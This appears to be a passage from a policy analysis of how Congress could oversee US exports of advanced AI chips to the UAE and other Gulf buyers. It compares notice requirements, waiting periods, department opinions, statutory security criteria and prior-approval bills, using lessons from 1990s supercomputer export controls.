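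Extra time to review a change does not guarantee that Congress gets good information about it. In July 1999 President Clinton announced that he would raise the computing speed at which exporters had to notify the government. Congress had until 23 January 2000 to review the change, and a House committee held a hearing during that period. GAO found that the president's report did not fully meet the law's requirements. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, found that many legislators were still dissatisfied years later because the notices did not clearly assess the effects on national security.

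The law originally made the president wait 180 days to raise a speed threshold. The administration, which had wanted 30 to 60 days, objected that this was too long. William Reinsch, the Commerce official responsible, said the 180-day wait would give officials "an incentive to do something sooner rather than later", according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. Congress cut that wait to 60 days in 2000 but kept the 120-day wait for countries.

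A wait would have done more harm in the UAE's case, because Emirati forces needed American equipment during the war with Iran. Congress could avoid most of that harm by making only the AI chips wait and letting military equipment, which BIS included in the same rule, ship immediately.

### Written opinions from the other departments

The 1997 law also let State, Defense or Energy require a licence by objecting to an export. An exporter had to give notice of each fast computer it planned to send to a listed country, and the departments then had 10 days to object in writing. At Defense, the objection had to come from an official at assistant-secretary level. Still, GAO reported in 1999 that most of the 938 proposed exports went ahead.

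Congress could adapt this by requiring signed opinions from all three departments before BIS upgrades a country or adds a company to the UAE list. If the committees received copies, legislators could see where the government's own experts disagreed without needing the same expertise. Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Meeks sought much the same material after the UAE upgrade. The law should require each department to answer, because the 1997 version treated silence as consent.

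But all three department secretaries work for the president. If he has already promised chips to Abu Dhabi, he can tell them to agree. Their staff may also write less frankly if they expect legislators to read the result. The requirement would then do little to stop a bad decision, though legislators would have a named official to question about it.

Two recent bills would strengthen the departments in other ways. *HR 7962* would change how they settle licensing disputes, but only for Russia and countries under arms embargo. H.R. 8036 would let the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy submit proposed rules to the Export Administration Review Board, the top committee for settling disputes between the departments. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the first bill 44 to 0 and the second 25 to 19, the narrowest margin among the 22 bills it passed that day in April, according to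 its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). H.R. 8036 could help Defense seek tighter rules for the UAE, but the right to propose rules would not itself require Commerce to consult Defense before loosening them.

### Security criteria in law

Congress could instead set the minimum terms itself and let BIS quickly approve any buyer that meets them. Mast's June 2026 amendment, one version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, takes this approach in its licence exemption for trusted American companies. BIS would have 90 days to seek public comment and write the detailed standards, which would also cover how companies repair and dispose of chips.

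If Congress extended the idea to Gulf companies, G42 and Humain would face the same published test. A Commerce secretary could no longer hold back chips to speed up an investment pledge, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025. This design should appeal to people who want Congress out of individual deals, because legislators would set the terms once and not review each order.

The government would lose some bargaining power in exchange. Commerce could not demand that G42 sell most of its shares to Americans unless the law required it. But the UAE might accept stricter terms in return for certainty. According to Just Security, the UAE's current status is vulnerable to a change in regional relationships or in Washington's leadership. A new president could not cancel a statute the way he could cancel a BIS rule.

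Numbers written into law go out of date quickly. The 1997 law applied to computers above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000. The law let the president raise the threshold, which had reached 85,000 by March 2001. A requirement for independent audits should last longer than a speed threshold, because it doesn't depend on how fast chips are. Khawam makes the related point that outright bans can survive through inertia after the reasons for them have gone.

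Criteria also need inspectors to enforce them. The 1997 law required Commerce to check every listed computer after delivery, but the department had checked only 104 of the 390 exported in fiscal 1998, or 27 percent, according to GAO. All 104 passed, but a check still under way found that two other computers might have gone to a military user. Nearly two-thirds of the unchecked computers were in China. CEPA raised the same problem about the Gulf deals in 2025, calling the agency that would enforce their security rules understaffed and underfunded.

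### Approval by Congress before any sale

The *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would give Congress the most control. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in August 2025. It would ban exports of advanced AI chips to China unless two things happened:

- Commerce approved the export after a review with State, Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.
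- Congress then enacted a joint resolution approving that particular export.

The bill would exempt humanitarian exports, US diplomatic buildings and repairs, and would expire after three years. Ami Bera, a co-sponsor, said such decisions "shouldn't be made unilaterally behind closed doors", the South Asian Herald reported.

Under the bill, a sale would be blocked if Congress did nothing, instead of going ahead. When Congress has to disapprove a sale to stop it, the president needs only 34 senators to sustain his veto. When Congress has to approve a sale, 41 senators can stop it with a filibuster, and the leaders of either chamber can stop it by not scheduling a vote. The bill provides no fast procedure for approval, so even a sale with majority support could fail for lack of time. Its sponsors may welcome that result for China, but both parties say they want some sales to the Gulf to go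 ahead, and there it would amount to a ban that Congress had not voted for.

The bill also seems to cover more chips than its sponsors need. It applies to any chip with either a TPP above 2,400 or a performance density of at least 1.6. Mast's amendment uses the same two figures but requires a chip to meet both. A density threshold alone sets no minimum for processing power, so Krishnamoorthi's bill could apply to small chips that nobody would put in a data centre.

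The bill had five Democratic co-sponsors and no Republican ones. AIP's *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its introduction. If it isn't enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to reintroduce it.

### Three Gulf decisions under each design

The next table applies each design to three decisions: G42's licence for 35,000 chips in November 2025, the UAE's upgrade in July 2026, and Stargate UAE, the data centre that G42 is building for OpenAI. It assumes that each design was already law and covered the Gulf. Each cell shows, in order, whether Congress would have known in time, whether it could have changed the terms, and how much delay the design would have added.

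| Design | G42's licence | The UAE's upgrade | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential notice of large licences | Yes; by persuasion; 20–40 days | No; no; none | Only once a company sought chips; chip conditions, by persuasion; 20–40 days per large licence |
| Public reports | No; only for later licences; none | No; no; none | No; only for later licences; none |
| 120-day wait for upgrades | No; no; none | Yes; by persuasion or a new law; 120 days | No; no; none |
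| Written opinions, copied to Congress | Yes, if copies came before approval; through a department's objection; none beyond the existing review | Yes, if copies came first; through a department's objection; about 10 days | Only once a company sought chips; chip conditions, through a department; none beyond the existing review |
| Security criteria in law | Not necessarily; yes, in advance; little if G42 already qualified | Not necessarily; yes, if the criteria also bound general rules; until recipients qualified | Not necessarily; yes, for security but not finance; little if the companies already qualified |
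| Approval before any sale | Yes; yes, by withholding approval; no limit | Yes, before chips moved; yes; no limit for chips | Yes, before chips moved but not before the contracts; yes; no limit |

The delays for notice and written opinions come from the arms-sale and supercomputer processes, so a chip law could set different ones.

Stargate UAE is the hardest case for these designs because they take effect when someone wants to ship chips. By then the companies have signed contracts and may have started building, so a refusal costs more and legislators have less room to ask for changes. The first two decisions, G42's licence and the UAE rule, are easier to cover. Congress could require both notice of large licences and a waiting period for country upgrades, which would have alerted it to both decisions in advance.

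### What happens if Congress or BIS does not do its part

A congressional majority that backs the president, or does not care about chips, could make several of these designs useless without repealing them. It could let a 120-day wait run out without holding a hearing or reading the departments' opinions. Confidential notice would be more useful under such a majority if senior minority members also received it, but they could not call hearings about what they read. Public reports depend least on the majority, since journalists and competitors can use them.

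Security criteria would bind BIS until Congress changed the law. But if BIS approved a company that did not meet them, outsiders would have little chance of challenging the decision in court under ECRA, so enforcement would again fall to the committees. Requiring Congress to approve sales in advance would have the opposite problem, because an indifferent majority would block every sale by doing nothing. Even a majority loyal to the president would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

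BIS staffing matters most for security criteria, which require audits and site visits, and for reports, which require complete records. Confidential notice adds work to every large licence, and a short-staffed bureau could take months to prepare a notice before any official period began. Staffing matters less for a country upgrade, which needs only one report, and for prior approval, which would leave BIS with few licences to monitor.

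The House Foreign Affairs Committee reports that at the same April meeting it voted 42 to 2 to make it easier to hire experts, 41 to 3 for more export control officers abroad, and 39 to 5 for better computer systems. Officers abroad would be especially useful under statutory criteria, because someone has to visit the data centres in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh.
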